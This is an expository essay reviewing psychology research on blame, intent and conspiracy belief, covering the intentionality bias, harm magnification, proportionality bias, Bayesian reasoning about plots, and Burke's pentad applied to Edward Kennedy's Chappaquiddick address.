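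In Rosset's first study, people read sentences about acts that somebody could do either on purpose or by accident, such as setting a house on fire, and chose between the two. The half who had to answer quickly chose "on purpose" more often. In the second study, people described the acts in their own words, with nothing to remind them of accidents. They gave more intentional readings, even for acts that are typically accidents, such as breaking a vase. In the third study, people who had judged whether acts were intentional remembered more of the unintentional ones than people who had judged whether the acts were pleasant. Rosset took this as a sign that they had worked harder on those sentences.

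Follow-up studies have disagreed. Bègue and colleagues, including Rosset, reported in 2010 that men who had drunk alcohol judged more such acts to be intentional than men who hadn't, which fits the idea that recognizing an act as accidental takes effort. But *Intentional Inferences Are Not More Likely than Unintentional Ones* (Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow, 2012) found evidence against the bias.

Even if hurried people do lean towards "on purpose", they may not have a general bias. Freestone's point about grammar applies here, since a sentence with a person as its subject and an active verb already suggests a purpose. Most of the actions we hear about are also deliberate, so "on purpose" is a sensible guess for anyone short of time. Researchers have also used sentences like Rosset's to study conspiracy belief, which a later section covers.

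### A dark wood and a failed bank

Explaining unemployment or a bank failure is a very different task from sensing a presence in a dark wood. A walker who hears an ambiguous sound has only a moment to judge whether anyone is there. Someone explaining a bank failure has days to think, relies mostly on what other people say, and already knows that agents were involved, because a bank has managers, depositors and regulators. They still have to work out which of these people mattered and what each intended. Their most likely mistake is therefore to exaggerate a real person's role, and an oversensitive agent detector wouldn't explain that mistake.

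The 1 per cent threshold doesn't apply to a newspaper reader either. A walker who runs from the wind suffers for his own mistake. If a reader wrongly decides that a manager wrecked the bank on purpose, much of the harm falls on the manager, and some falls on future depositors if nobody fixes the real problem. There is no obvious reason to think that missing a culprit is 100 times worse than wrongly blaming someone. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the reader should blame someone only when that person is more than 50 per cent likely to be guilty.

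So we can learn very little about how people explain a bank failure from the experiments with shapes, noisy pictures and virtual forests. Rosset's work is more relevant because it tests how people judge intent, but each of her test sentences describes one person's act. In a bank run, every depositor withdraws money on purpose, but nobody intends the collapse. People with a bias towards seeing acts as deliberate would be right about the withdrawals, and the bias might not affect what they think about the collapse.

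Willard and Russell-Wilks offer a more relevant theory in place of HADD. They think people use minds to explain important events when they have no simpler explanation, and that doing so is slow and effortful rather than automatic. A mind also gives people something to act on, since anyone who believes an angry spirit caused a storm can try to appease the spirit. There is some experimental support for this theory. In 2010, Waytz and colleagues found that people attributed more humanlike minds to non-human things when these seemed unpredictable.

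One of their examples is the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard's account of the Azande of Central Africa. When a granary collapsed on some people, the Azande blamed witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard told them that termites had caused the collapse, but they already knew that. They wanted to know why it had fallen at that moment and on those people. A worker who loses a job in a recession could understand what a recession is and still ask much the same question.

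If this theory is right, people should be quickest to suspect a villain when a harm matters to them and they don't understand how it happens. They should suspect one less often once a mechanical explanation becomes familiar, as happened when germs replaced spirits as the usual explanation of disease. But the Azande example suggests that some people would still look for a culprit. Willard and Russell-Wilks developed the theory to explain religion, and their evidence is about things like weather, illness and gods, so applying it to the economy is an extrapolation.

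For *Human Foibles or Systemic Failure* (2010), David Leiser and colleagues surveyed volunteers in several countries during the financial crisis of 2008–09. They found two broad ways of thinking about the crisis. One explained it by the moral and intellectual failings of individuals, and the other treated the economy as a complex system that goes through cycles. This suggests that ordinary people can think of a crisis as systemic. But the respondents rated causes that the researchers had listed, so we don't know which kind of explanation they would have thought of first.

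## Does the same harm seem larger when it was intended?

Harm magnification is the tendency to judge the same damage as larger when someone intended it. If the tendency is strong, a harm with a villain will seem worse than an equally damaging systemic harm, and may therefore attract more money and attention. Much of the evidence comes from two psychologists at Princeton University.

### The chief executive and the river

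In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Ames and Fiske (2013) first had 80 participants read about a profit-sharing company whose chief executive made a bad investment, which cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and the others read that he had done it on purpose so that the employees would work harder for profits in future. The financial loss was the same in both versions. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, participants who thought he had acted on purpose rated the harm to the employees 39 per cent higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the others did.

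Judging a harm as larger because it was intended isn't necessarily a mistake. Employees whose boss cuts their pay deliberately have reason to trust him less and to fear another cut, and a participant could reasonably count that as extra harm.

A later experiment was a cleaner test because the harm had a known dollar value. Participants read about a town with a severe water shortage, then saw the damages appear on a screen in quick succession, such as $80 to replace lost medical supplies and $600 for lost crops. They were asked to estimate the total, which was $2,862. Those who thought nobody had meant to cause the shortage estimated $2,753 on average, about 4 per cent too low. Those who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose estimated $5,120 on average, 79 per cent too high.

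Accounts differ on what the more accurate group had read. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* and a blog post about the research, *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), describe a lack of rain. If it was a lack of rain, the two groups differed in whether a person was involved as well as in whether anyone meant harm, so we can't tell which difference raised the estimates.

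Paying people for accuracy did not remove the gap. Ames and Fiske also asked people to give the sum of the damages and the punitive damages separately, and people still overestimated the sum when they thought the harm was deliberate. So they weren't just including a punishment in their estimate of the damages.

The river comparison had only 55 participants, so a few wild guesses could have shifted the average a lot. The pattern is unlikely to be pure chance, because it appeared in more than one study, but the true effect could be much smaller than 79 per cent.

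*Making the Bad Seem Worse* also notes that people exaggerated the intended harm and did not understate the unintended one. If that holds more widely, people can estimate a harm with no culprit fairly accurately, and it seems small only in comparison with a harm that has one. But the participants had an itemised list of the damage. Few real systemic harms come with such a list, so someone has to find the losses before anyone can add them up.

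Ames and Fiske suggest that harm magnification may help explain why policymakers spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism compared with malnutrition or global warming. Their experiments didn't test this, and governments have a good reason to treat terrorists differently from droughts, because a terrorist can study the defences and try again.

### The motive to blame

Ames and Fiske think people exaggerate an intended harm because they are building a case against the person who did it. In some of their studies, which compared a deliberate act with an accident by the same person, they measured how much participants wanted to blame, condemn and punish him. They could then divide the effect of intent into two parts:

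total effect of intent on estimated harm = (effect of intent on the wish to blame × effect of the wish to blame on estimated harm) + remaining effect of intent

They reported full mediation, which means that the part running through the wish to blame accounted for the whole effect.

This analysis can't establish whether the desire to blame came before the judgment that the harm was large. The experimenters chose who read about a deliberate act, but not how much each reader wanted to blame someone. Some readers may have wanted to blame more because they already thought the damage was great, and the statistics would look much the same.

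Psychologists tend to infer people's motive to blame from how blameworthy they say the culprit is, but a high rating may only mean that he deserves blame. Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, tried to measure the motive more directly. They used methods from animal research, where scientists can judge how much an animal wants something by what it chooses and how hard it works. Participants could blame, condemn and punish, or do other appealing tasks instead, and they chose blaming more when the harm was intentional. A further experiment measured the motive by effort, speed and persistence in blaming.

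The 2015 experiments are good evidence that intent makes people want to blame someone. To show that this desire inflates their estimates of the harm, researchers would have to change the desire while keeping the intent the same. For example, they could tell half the participants that a court had already punished the man who diverted the river, and see whether those participants gave lower estimates.

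A preliminary experiment in the 2015 paper found harm magnification again and ruled out an alternative explanation for the earlier results, but the same two researchers ran it. An independent repeat of the river study with several hundred people would give a much better estimate of the size of the effect.

### Electric shocks and dead birds

Intent may also change how a harm feels to the person who suffers it. In *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (Gray and Wegner, 2008), each participant met a study partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. From another room, the partner chose which of two tasks the participant would do. On the key trials, the choice was between comparing the pitch of two tones and receiving an electric shock and rating it.

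In the intentional condition, the partner chose the shock. In the unintentional condition, the partner chose the tones, but participants got a shock anyway because the experimenters had switched the tasks. Participants knew about the switch and knew that the partner hadn't been told. In both conditions, participants saw on a screen what was coming. The experimenters had set the voltage for each person in advance.

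Gray and Wegner analysed data from 43 of the 48 participants. On a seven-point scale of discomfort, people rated the intended shocks at 3.62 on average and the unintended ones at 3.00 (p = .03). The difference is about 0.68 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium to large. With so few people, though, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.2 points on the scale. Discomfort from the unintended shocks also fell as the experiment went on, but discomfort from the intended ones did not.

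This result doesn't show that malice makes pain worse. The partner in the unintentional condition had tried to spare the participant, and that kindness may have made the shock easier to bear. Adding a third group, whose shocks came from a computer that nobody controlled, could separate the two effects. That group would also be more like the victims of a failure with no culprit.

Damage may seem worse just because humans caused it, even if nobody meant any harm. In *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) report four experiments in which people judged the same bad outcome more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. One of their examples is the number of birds killed by an oil spill. Oil companies don't normally want to kill birds, though people may well think the company was careless.

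Siegrist and Sütterlin explain the result by the affect heuristic, in which people's feelings about a hazard influence how they interpret new information about it. They also gave people identical risk information about nuclear and solar power, and people judged nuclear power more negatively. Humans build both, so a dislike of human causes can't explain this difference, but a dislike of nuclear power can. Harm caused by an industry people dislike could therefore seem larger, much as harm caused by a villain does. If people already disliked AI, an AI failure with no culprit might look worse to them than a natural disaster of the same size.

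### From suffering back to a culprit

So far, the presence of a culprit has made the harm look larger. People may also infer a culprit from a harm. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) propose that people judge morality by a simple template of two minds, an agent who intends harm and a patient who suffers it. If so, seeing one should prompt people to infer the other, a process called dyadic completion.

Scientific American's *God's in Mississippi, where the gettin' is good* describes an experiment in which Gray and Wegner told people a story about a family and rising water. In some versions a dam worker was at fault, and in others there was no dam worker. The water either drowned the family or only ruined their lunch. People held God more responsible for the drowning when there was no dam worker to blame. They didn't blame God when only the lunch was ruined.

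The same two psychologists built an index of suffering for each American state from figures such as infant mortality, cancer deaths and violent crime, and found that belief in God was more common where people suffered more. This is much weaker evidence, because poverty could make a state both unhealthier and more religious, and people in trouble may turn to God for comfort without blaming him.

Pew Research Center (2021) asked 6,485 American adults how they make sense of bad things happening to people. The most common explanation was chance. Baptist Standard's *Most Americans don’t blame God for bad things in life* (2021) reports that 71 per cent agreed that suffering is mostly a consequence of people's own actions. Many also blamed the way society is structured. Light of Truth's *Why Bad Things Happen to People, According to 6,500 Americans* reports that relatively few believers blamed God.

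The survey is consistent with the drowning experiment, because people could blame God more when there is no dam worker and still not blame him much. Believers may also be reluctant to tell a pollster that they blame God. But the answers about chance and society show that people can explain suffering without a culprit, at least when they think about it in general. Dyadic completion may be stronger when they think about a particular family that drowned. Even so, many participants in the experiment presumably already believed in God, so it doesn't show that people will invent an agent to blame.

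Completion also seems to work from culprit to victim. Scientific American describes a study in which people read about Ann, a hospital patient in a persistent vegetative state. When a nurse cut off her food supply to make money, readers thought Ann was more conscious and more able to feel pain than when the nurse took good care of her. They also thought she had more of a mind when the nurse acted on purpose than by accident. The results were similar when Ann was a corpse or a robot.

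*The theory of dyadic morality* (2018) opens with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers judge at once that he has done something immoral, although "gish" isn't a word. Once people have an agent and a victim, they need little else to see wrongdoing. The example doesn't show whether they would supply an agent if none were mentioned, because it already includes the man and his intention.

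There is better evidence that people read a guilty state of mind into somebody who is already in the story. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews several such findings. Kneer and Machery found in 2019 that people inferred more negligence from the same careless act when it did severe harm. Participants also wanted a harsher penalty, even after the researchers controlled for the difference in perceived negligence. Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that people called a side effect intentional if it damaged the environment, but not if it helped the environment. Neither side effect was the person's aim, so whether people call an effect intentional depends partly on how bad it is.

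If harm makes people see more fault, and fault makes them see more harm, the two could reinforce each other. A reader who hears about a large bank failure might infer that the manager was reckless, then think the losses must be even larger, and so become surer that the manager was reckless. This is speculation, because each experiment tested only one direction. The process would also need someone to blame from the start, so it helps to explain how a minor agent's role grows, but not how people invent a saboteur.

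### Where intent counts for less

Ames and Fiske's finding may not apply to every kind of harm, because the weight people give to intent varies. Young and Saxe (2011) found that intent mattered less for "impure" acts, such as incest or consuming taboo substances, than for harmful ones. People thought it much less wrong to poison a colleague's coffee by accident than on purpose, but only slightly less wrong to rinse your mouth with urine by accident.

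Critics objected that the impure acts were also stranger and less severe, and that they mostly affected the person who did them. Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur used more closely matched acts, such as breaking wind in a full lift (impure) or pressing all its buttons (harmful) just before getting out. With 237 participants and 14 scenarios, they found that intent had a large effect, with no significant difference between the two kinds of act. Sweetman and McManus, in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, repeated the experiment with 234 participants and found a small difference, as they did in the original data when they used a statistical model better suited to rating scales. So intent probably matters slightly less for impure acts, but the difference is much smaller than the early examples suggested. A bank failure or a faulty AI system belongs with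 the harmful acts, for which intent matters more.

The review *Partisan Animosity as Blame* concludes that people across cultures blame intended violations more than unintended ones. In *Which Matters More* (Li, Xiao and Sun, 2025), 623 people in China read short stories about harm and rated the intent, the outcome and the blame. Blame was 0.70 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived intent, and 0.26 higher for each standard deviation increase in how bad the outcome seemed. When participants imagined themselves as the victim, however, the outcome mattered more to them than the intent. Intent also predicted an observer's blame less well when the outcome was severe.

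That last result is a reason for caution, because a pay cut and $2,862 of water damage are modest harms. Li and colleagues measured blame, not how large the damage seemed. But if intent matters less to people as a harm grows, harm magnification may also be weaker in a disaster. An AI failure that killed thousands of people might then not seem much smaller because it had no villain.

### A harm that nobody in particular caused

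The studies of harm magnification described here all compare intended harm with accidental harm, or a human cause with a natural one. None tested a systemic harm, so we can't tell from them whether people would treat a bank run like a drought, an oil spill or a crime. We also can't tell how people would treat harm from an AI system that drifts, although a later section covers evidence that people feel less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

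Across seven studies with 1,052 people, *Praise many, blame fewer* found that people tend to share praise widely when a group succeeds but blame only a few members when it fails, in cases including sports championships and business decisions. *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings, increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* (2018) reports that people often see a chief executive as the human embodiment of the whole organisation, which makes the chief executive an obvious candidate for blame. So people who look into a systemic harm may well settle on a few culprits. But a losing team does have members who played badly, and blaming them may be fair. In the first paper's computer models, narrow blame was often a good strategy for improving a group.

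Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2024), in *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events*, studied a collective cause. Climate research can estimate humanity's contribution to a past disaster, and they ran an online experiment with 3,031 participants to test whether such information changes what people do next. It helped to prevent further bad events, even though it seemed to be of no use for the decision participants faced. People can evidently respond to a human cause even when there is no villain. However, the experiment measured participants' behaviour, not how large they thought the harm was.

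A small change to the river study would fill the gap. As before, one group would read that a man had diverted the river and another that there had been no rain. A third would read that 200 farms upstream had each drawn slightly more water than usual, all within their legal limits, and that no single farm had made a noticeable difference. All three groups would see the same $2,862 of damage. If the third group's estimate came close to that figure, a systemic harm would seem smaller than an equally damaging crime, because people would exaggerate only the crime. An estimate near $5,000 would mean either that people can exaggerate a harm without a villain or that they had seen a villain among the farmers. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers should also ask participants whom, if anyone, they blamed.

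## Why do large events attract stories of a hidden plot?

Someone who hears that 200 farms have drained a river may suspect that the farmers planned it together. The philosopher Karl Popper called the general form of this suspicion "the conspiracy theory of society" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). People who hold this theory explain a war, a slump or a shortage by finding the people who wanted it and secretly brought it about. Popper thought the idea came from religion. Homer's gods plotted the events of the Trojan War, and later believers in conspiracies put powerful people in the gods' place.

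Popper replied that people's actions constantly have effects nobody intended. Big Think retells his example of a man who buys a house, which makes the remaining houses slightly more expensive. The buyer didn't mean to raise prices, but a believer in the conspiracy theory of society would suspect a ring of estate agents. This is a systemic effect by the replacement test, because any other buyer would have raised prices just as much.

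Popper also argued that conspiracies are common but rarely succeed, and this argument is weaker. The philosopher Charles Pigden points out in *Popper Revisited Or What Is Wrong With Conspiracy Theories?* that every coup needs a conspiracy and that some coups succeed. In 1688, English nobles and army officers secretly arranged to help William of Orange take the throne from James II, and they succeeded. Failed plots can matter too. Communist hardliners failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991, but their attempt hastened the end of the Soviet Union. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) is also unconvinced by the arguments that they do.

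Pigden mainly complains that Popper refuted a view nobody holds, since even people who see plots everywhere know that plots can fail. He thinks others misuse Popper to dismiss particular accusations without looking at the evidence. For example, when George II became king of Great Britain, he put off announcing his prime minister, and rival factions in Parliament competed for his favour by voting him a much larger income. Queen Caroline may have advised him to wait for that reason, or he may have been undecided. We could find out which only from evidence about the court. Pigden is right about this, but his criticism does not apply to the example of the house buyer.

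### Large events and large causes

Proportionality bias is the expectation that a large event has a large cause. Brotherton and French (2014), in *Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy*, attribute it to the representativeness heuristic, a habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches what we expect. If people expect causes to resemble their effects, a lone gunman seems too small a cause for the death of a president, and a plot seems a better match.

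Leman and Cinnirella, in *A major event has a major cause* (2007), gave 64 participants one of four versions of a report about an attack on a fictional president. Participants were more likely to endorse a conspiracy theory when the president died than when he survived. The effect did not depend on how strongly they believed in real conspiracy theories. But only about 16 people read each version, and the versions differed in more than the size of the consequences. An attack that kills its target may also have been better organised.

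LeBoeuf and Norton (2012), in *Consequence-Cause Matching*, avoided the second problem by keeping the event the same and changing only what happened afterwards. In one study, participants read that an assassin kills the president of a small, peaceful country. A British newspaper criticises the dead president, which sets off protests and terrorist attacks against Britain. In one version, Britain's prime minister responds aggressively and triggers a world war, and in the other, the prime minister responds peacefully and the attacks stop. Neither ending is evidence about the assassin, but participants were more likely to attribute the killing to a conspiracy rather than a lone gunman when war followed.

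Three other studies worked in much the same way. A 2010 draft of the paper gives these results:

| Event | Participants | "Large" cause (and alternative) | Chose the large cause after large consequences | Chose it after small consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional assassination | 74 | Conspiracy (lone gunman) | 76% | 54% |
| Kennedy assassination | 224 | Conspiracy | 75% | 64% |
| Computer crash | 129 | Malicious virus (faulty fan) | 73% | 56% |
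| Disease in a zoo | 130 | Bear (rabbit) | 36% | 20% |

In the Kennedy study, everyone read that 40,000 more Americans died in Vietnam, but only some read that the assassination had prolonged the war. In the computer study, a student lost an essay in the crash. In one version his professor gave him more time, and in the other the professor refused and the student lost a job as a result. In the zoo study, every animal caught the disease, and participants guessed which new arrival had brought it.

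The four differences have p-values from .04 to .055, close to the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. Such p-values suggest that each study had roughly an even chance of a result that good. If so, four in a row would happen about one time in 16. The researchers may have been lucky, or other attempts may have gone unreported. A large preregistered repeat, in which researchers publish their prediction and analysis plan before collecting data, would give a firmer estimate.

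These studies are also weak evidence about villains. In the fictional assassination, both answers involved villains, so participants were only choosing how many there were. The computer virus was malicious and the fan was not, so people who chose the virus may have wanted a malicious cause rather than a large one. The bear was a large cause without malice, but 64 per cent of participants chose the rabbit even when most of the animals died.

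Proportionality bias alone should leave people satisfied with any cause that is large enough, even if it involves no plot. For example, a bank can fail because 10,000 depositors each decide to withdraw their money. None of the four studies offered participants an explanation of this kind.

The size of the official cause may matter as much as the size of the event. Vonasch, Dore and Felicite (2022), in *The Psychological Origins of Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, varied both in two experiments with 577 people, using invented events. People believed the official cause less when the event was large and when the cause was small, and this doubt accounted statistically for their greater belief in a plot. As with Ames and Fiske's analysis of blame, the statistics can't establish which came first, because people who find a plot attractive may doubt the official cause for that reason. Dore's example is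 the COVID-19 pandemic, a huge event that the official explanation traces to a market in Wuhan. The team also found the pattern among the most popular conspiracy theories on Reddit.

Opinion polls fit this model better than one based only on the size of the event. The American politics blog USApp reports that as many as 60 per cent of Americans believe in a Kennedy conspiracy, while 25 per cent thought in 2016 that their government had definitely or probably planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks killed almost 3,000 people, but the official explanation is already a large al-Qaeda conspiracy, whereas the official explanation of Kennedy's death is that one man killed him. The comparison is rough, because a Kennedy conspiracy could involve anybody and the 11 September question was only about the government.

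People can also suspect a plot when the target of an assassination attempt survives. *It's not social media* (Dolan, 2025) reports that conspiracy theories spread widely after the failed attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024. This doesn't contradict Leman and Cinnirella, because an attempt to kill a presidential candidate is still a major event. We can't know how many more people would have believed the theories if he had died.

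People may also be able to learn to accept small causes. In another of LeBoeuf and Norton's experiments, 148 students watched one of two clips from *The Simpsons* before reading about the computer crash that caused a student to lose his job. In one clip, a character travels back in time and his small actions have enormous consequences. After that clip, 44 per cent chose the virus as the cause, compared with 59 per cent after the other clip (p = .07). The students then chose whether to spend a million-dollar grant on virus protection or scholarships. In the first group, 22 per cent chose virus protection, compared with 40 per cent in the second (p = .02). If this holds up, the size of the cause people expect also affects which remedy they will pay for.

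### When success is evidence of a plot

In 1979 the psychologists Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques offered a more charitable explanation. People may think that a group of plotters is more likely to succeed in killing a president than a lone attacker is. If that is true, a successful assassination is evidence of a plot.

Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that one attack in five is the work of a plot, that plots succeed half the time, and that lone attackers succeed one time in ten. These numbers are only illustrative. After a successful attack,

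P(plot given success) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56

After a failed attack, the same rule gives 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.72), or about 0.12. So someone who reasons correctly could think a plot more than four times as likely when the president dies as when the attack fails. This could explain Leman and Cinnirella's result without any bias.

Popper's claim that few plots succeed does not affect this calculation, because only the ratio of the two success rates matters. If plots succeeded 5 per cent of the time and lone attackers 1 per cent, the answer would still be 0.56. The inference would fail if plots succeeded no more often than lone attackers, perhaps because one of the plotters usually reveals the plan.

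The inference also works only for consequences that depend on the attackers. In LeBoeuf and Norton's fictional assassination, the prime minister's response decided whether there was a war, so McCauley and Jacques's explanation doesn't account for the gap between 76 and 54 per cent. The Kennedy study is less clear, because if Kennedy's death prolonged the war, anyone who wanted a longer war had a motive to kill him, and a participant could reasonably take that as some evidence of a plot.

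Even a single fact can be hard to interpret. Lee Harvey Oswald had a job in the building on Kennedy's route before anyone chose the route. A correspondent asked the statistician Andrew Gelman whether this counted against a conspiracy. Gelman (2013), in *Oswald evidence*, replied that whether it makes a conspiracy more or less likely depends on the model. The fact rules out a plot that got Oswald the job so that he could shoot Kennedy, but plotters could have recruited him because he already worked there.

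For systemic harms such as traffic jams and bank runs, the calculation leaves out the most important possibility, that nobody attacked anything. An assassination always has an assassin, so there we only have to ask whether he had help. With 28 or more cars on the stadium ring, a jam was likely whether or not anyone wanted one, so it was hardly evidence of a saboteur.

Suppose a bank has lent so recklessly that it has a 50 per cent chance of failing this year, whether or not there is a plot against it. If it fails, the probability of a plot is unchanged. That probability should also have started much lower than 0.2, because there was no shot to show that anybody was trying to do harm. If it started at 0.01, the failure would raise it only to about 0.05, even if a plot made failure five times as likely. Someone who reasons about a bank failure as if it were the shooting of a president will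 therefore suspect a plot far too readily.

### Seeing intention and joining events together

Some people may believe in plots because they are quick to see acts as deliberate. Brotherton and French (2015), in *Intention Seekers*, tested this with ambiguous acts like those Rosset used. In two studies, people who believed more strongly in conspiracy theories judged more of the acts to be intentional. They were also more likely to see human qualities in non-human things. The researchers expected their bias toward seeing intent to explain this second link, but it didn't.

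Even the link with ambiguous acts is uncertain. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* notes that not all studies find it. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who thinks the world is full of plots has good reason to doubt that things happen by accident.

Brotherton and French (2014) studied a different mistake, the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Participants read about Patrick, who works for a drug company and discovers that one of its products is linked to heart disease. They estimated the chances that a computer failure destroyed his data, that his bosses took him off the project, and that both happened. The two events together can't be more likely than either one alone, but they suggest a cover-up, which can make the pair seem more plausible.

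People who believed more in conspiracy theories made such mistakes more often, in one study of 91 members of the public and another of 95 students. In the first study, they also did so more often on questions that didn't involve a plot, such as whether it was a warm day and people were sitting in a beer garden. They may therefore have a general difficulty with probability rather than a special interest in villains.

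Existing beliefs in conspiracy theories may matter more for how people revise an explanation than for the one they start with. *Beliefs in conspiracy theories and the need for cognitive closure* describes a study in which 86 people rated three times how likely it was that a conspiracy explained a fictitious event. Believers and non-believers in conspiracy theories gave similar ratings at first. By the third rating, believers thought a conspiracy more likely than non-believers did, though only the non-believers' ratings had changed significantly.

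### Do people need an enemy?

Other psychologists explain the appeal of plots by people's motives. In 2010 Daniel Sullivan, Mark Landau and Zachary Rothschild proposed that people exaggerate the power of their enemies to feel more in control. An ordinary person can do little about an economy that could collapse for many unrelated reasons. An enemy may be frightening, but people can watch him, avoid him or fight back. The researchers reported experiments in which threats to people's sense of control led them to credit personal and political enemies with more influence.

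LeBoeuf and Norton found something similar when they asked students to write about a time when life had been either unpredictable or predictable, then to explain the computer crash. Among students who wrote about unpredictability, 44 per cent blamed the virus when the consequences were large and 20 per cent when they were small. Among those who wrote about predictability, the figures were 43 and 41 per cent. The analysis included only 131 students, though, and a rough calculation suggests that the two groups could easily have differed this much by chance.

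*Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* describes a more direct test, which found no effect. Researchers lowered some people's sense of control, raised others' and left a third group's alone. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with 14 conspiracy theories was 2.03 in the low-control group, 2.13 in the high-control group and 2.03 in the neutral group. The study had 281 participants, enough to detect quite a small effect. The result counts against the idea that feeling powerless makes people believe in conspiracies generally. It is weaker evidence against the claim by Sullivan and his colleagues, which was about enemies people already had.

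Scapegoating is a different motive, in which people blame a minority or another group for their own group's troubles. The accuser may also have something to gain. *Deconstructing the Conspiratorial Mind* cites Philip IV of France, who accused the Knights Templar of conspiring against Christianity and then confiscated their wealth. He could have done this without feeling threatened by them.

If people believe in hidden plots in order to protect their group's image, they should believe in them more readily when someone blames the group for its own troubles. Nera, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Does Being Confronted With Internal Attributions...*, tested this in five preregistered experiments with 2,695 people. In the first, British women read about the gender pay gap and then saw a comment saying either that the gap would disappear if women were more persistent in their careers or that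 the system was the problem. They then read another comment claiming that powerful men were secretly working to keep women unequal. Other experiments asked poor people about economic inequality.

Blaming the group did not increase belief in a plot. Across the five experiments, the data were about 38 times more likely if there was no such effect than if there was one. Nera and colleagues also found no good evidence that blaming the group made people like or agree with the conspiracy theorist more. Three preliminary studies had seemed to show both effects, but there the conspiracy theorist began by attacking the earlier comment with words such as "You are wrong!", so participants may simply have been glad that somebody had answered an insult.

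The result is much stronger than most of the evidence for the motive accounts, but it doesn't rule out scapegoating. The experiments tested plots by powerful people, whereas scapegoats are often minorities, and reading one comment is a mild threat compared with losing a job. The researchers also suggest that participants may have been reluctant to admit to a belief that others look down on.

Women who read that the system was the problem were about as willing to believe in a plot as those who read that women were the problem. To find out whether a systemic explanation makes a plot less attractive, researchers would also need a group that read no explanation.

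## What changes when the cause is placed in the person or in the setting?

The two comments about the gender pay gap put its cause in different places, one in women and the other in the system. The American literary theorist Kenneth Burke offered a vocabulary for such choices in *A Grammar of Motives* (1945). He thought that a full account of why somebody did something has to cover five things:

- Act: what the person did.
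- Scene: where and when they did it, including the wider circumstances.
- Agent: who did it.
- Agency: the means they used.
- Purpose: what they did it for.

Burke used "agency" to mean only the instrument, such as a knife or a telephone, whereas in "agency detection" the word refers to something that has aims.

Burke uses "ratio" to mean a pairing of two terms in which one accounts for the other. Saying that a man ran because the building was on fire uses the scene–act ratio, and saying that he ran because he is a coward uses the agent–act ratio. Burke took an example of the scene–act ratio from *Hamlet*, where Horatio warns the prince that the mere height of a cliff can put desperate thoughts into a man's head. The fire and the cowardice may both explain why the man ran, so a speaker can shift responsibility between the setting and the man without saying anything false.

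### Kennedy at Chappaquiddick

On the night of 18 July 1969, Senator Edward Kennedy drove off a bridge on Chappaquiddick Island in Massachusetts, and his passenger, Mary Jo Kopechne, died. He did not report the crash to the police until the next morning. A week later he pleaded guilty to leaving the scene of an accident and explained himself in a national broadcast.

Ling (1970) applied Burke's terms to the speech in *A pentadic analysis of senator Edward Kennedy's address*, which Florida International University's *A Rhetorical Examination of Motives* summarises. The agent was Kennedy, and the act was his failure to report the accident at once. The agency was whatever means he had of reporting it, and the purpose was to meet his legal and moral duties. The scene was the events surrounding the death, and Ling argued that Kennedy made the scene the controlling element.

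Kennedy's *Chappaquiddick Address to the People of Massachusetts* (1969) describes the setting at length. The road was unlit, and the bridge was narrow and had no guard rails. Water filled the car, and he felt himself drowning. He dived repeatedly for his passenger until he was exhausted, and his doctors told him he had a concussion and shock. He had even wondered that night whether "some awful curse" hung over his family. Yet he called his failure to report the accident "indefensible" and said he did not want to escape responsibility by blaming the trauma or anyone else. Ling thought Kennedy had still presented himself as a helpless victim of the situation.

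The replacement test gives different results for the crash and the delay. Another driver might well have gone off the same bridge, and a guard rail might save the next one. But neither the missing rail nor the dark road explains why Kennedy waited until morning to call the police. By his own account, he walked back to the party, fetched two friends, told them not to alarm the other women, swam across the ferry channel and spoke to a hotel clerk. In the morning he tried to telephone a legal adviser before he reported the accident. Shock may explain some of this. A listener who had accepted the dark road as the reason for the crash could easily let it excuse the delay as well.

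In the second half of the speech, Kennedy asked the voters of Massachusetts whether he should resign. In Ling's reading, the voters now became the agents and the rumours about Kennedy's conduct became the scene. Kennedy said that a senator who had lost the people's confidence, "with or without justification", should go, which suggested that anyone who wanted him out believed gossip.

The state's voters responded favourably, but in polls close to 90 per cent of people thought Kennedy had hurt his chances of becoming president. One of Ling's reasons was that Kennedy had described himself as unable to act in extraordinary conditions, which nobody wants in a president. Blaming the scene made him look less guilty but also less capable. This is one critic's reading of one speech, though, and the polls may reflect Kopechne's death more than anything Kennedy said about it.

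### From accident towards intent

Kennedy had an obvious reason to put the cause in the setting. The political scientist Deborah Stone described the opposite effort in 1989, in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*. She sorted explanations of social problems by whether anyone was guiding the action and whether anyone intended its effects. The examples in this table apply her four types to a dangerous road:

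| | Unintended effects | Intended effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Unguided action** | Accident: a car skids on ice and hits a pedestrian | Mechanical cause: a clerk refuses a crossing because a rule written to keep traffic fast leaves no choice |
| **Guided action** | Inadvertence: the city widens the road to cut delays, and drivers speed up | Intent: a driver aims at a pedestrian |

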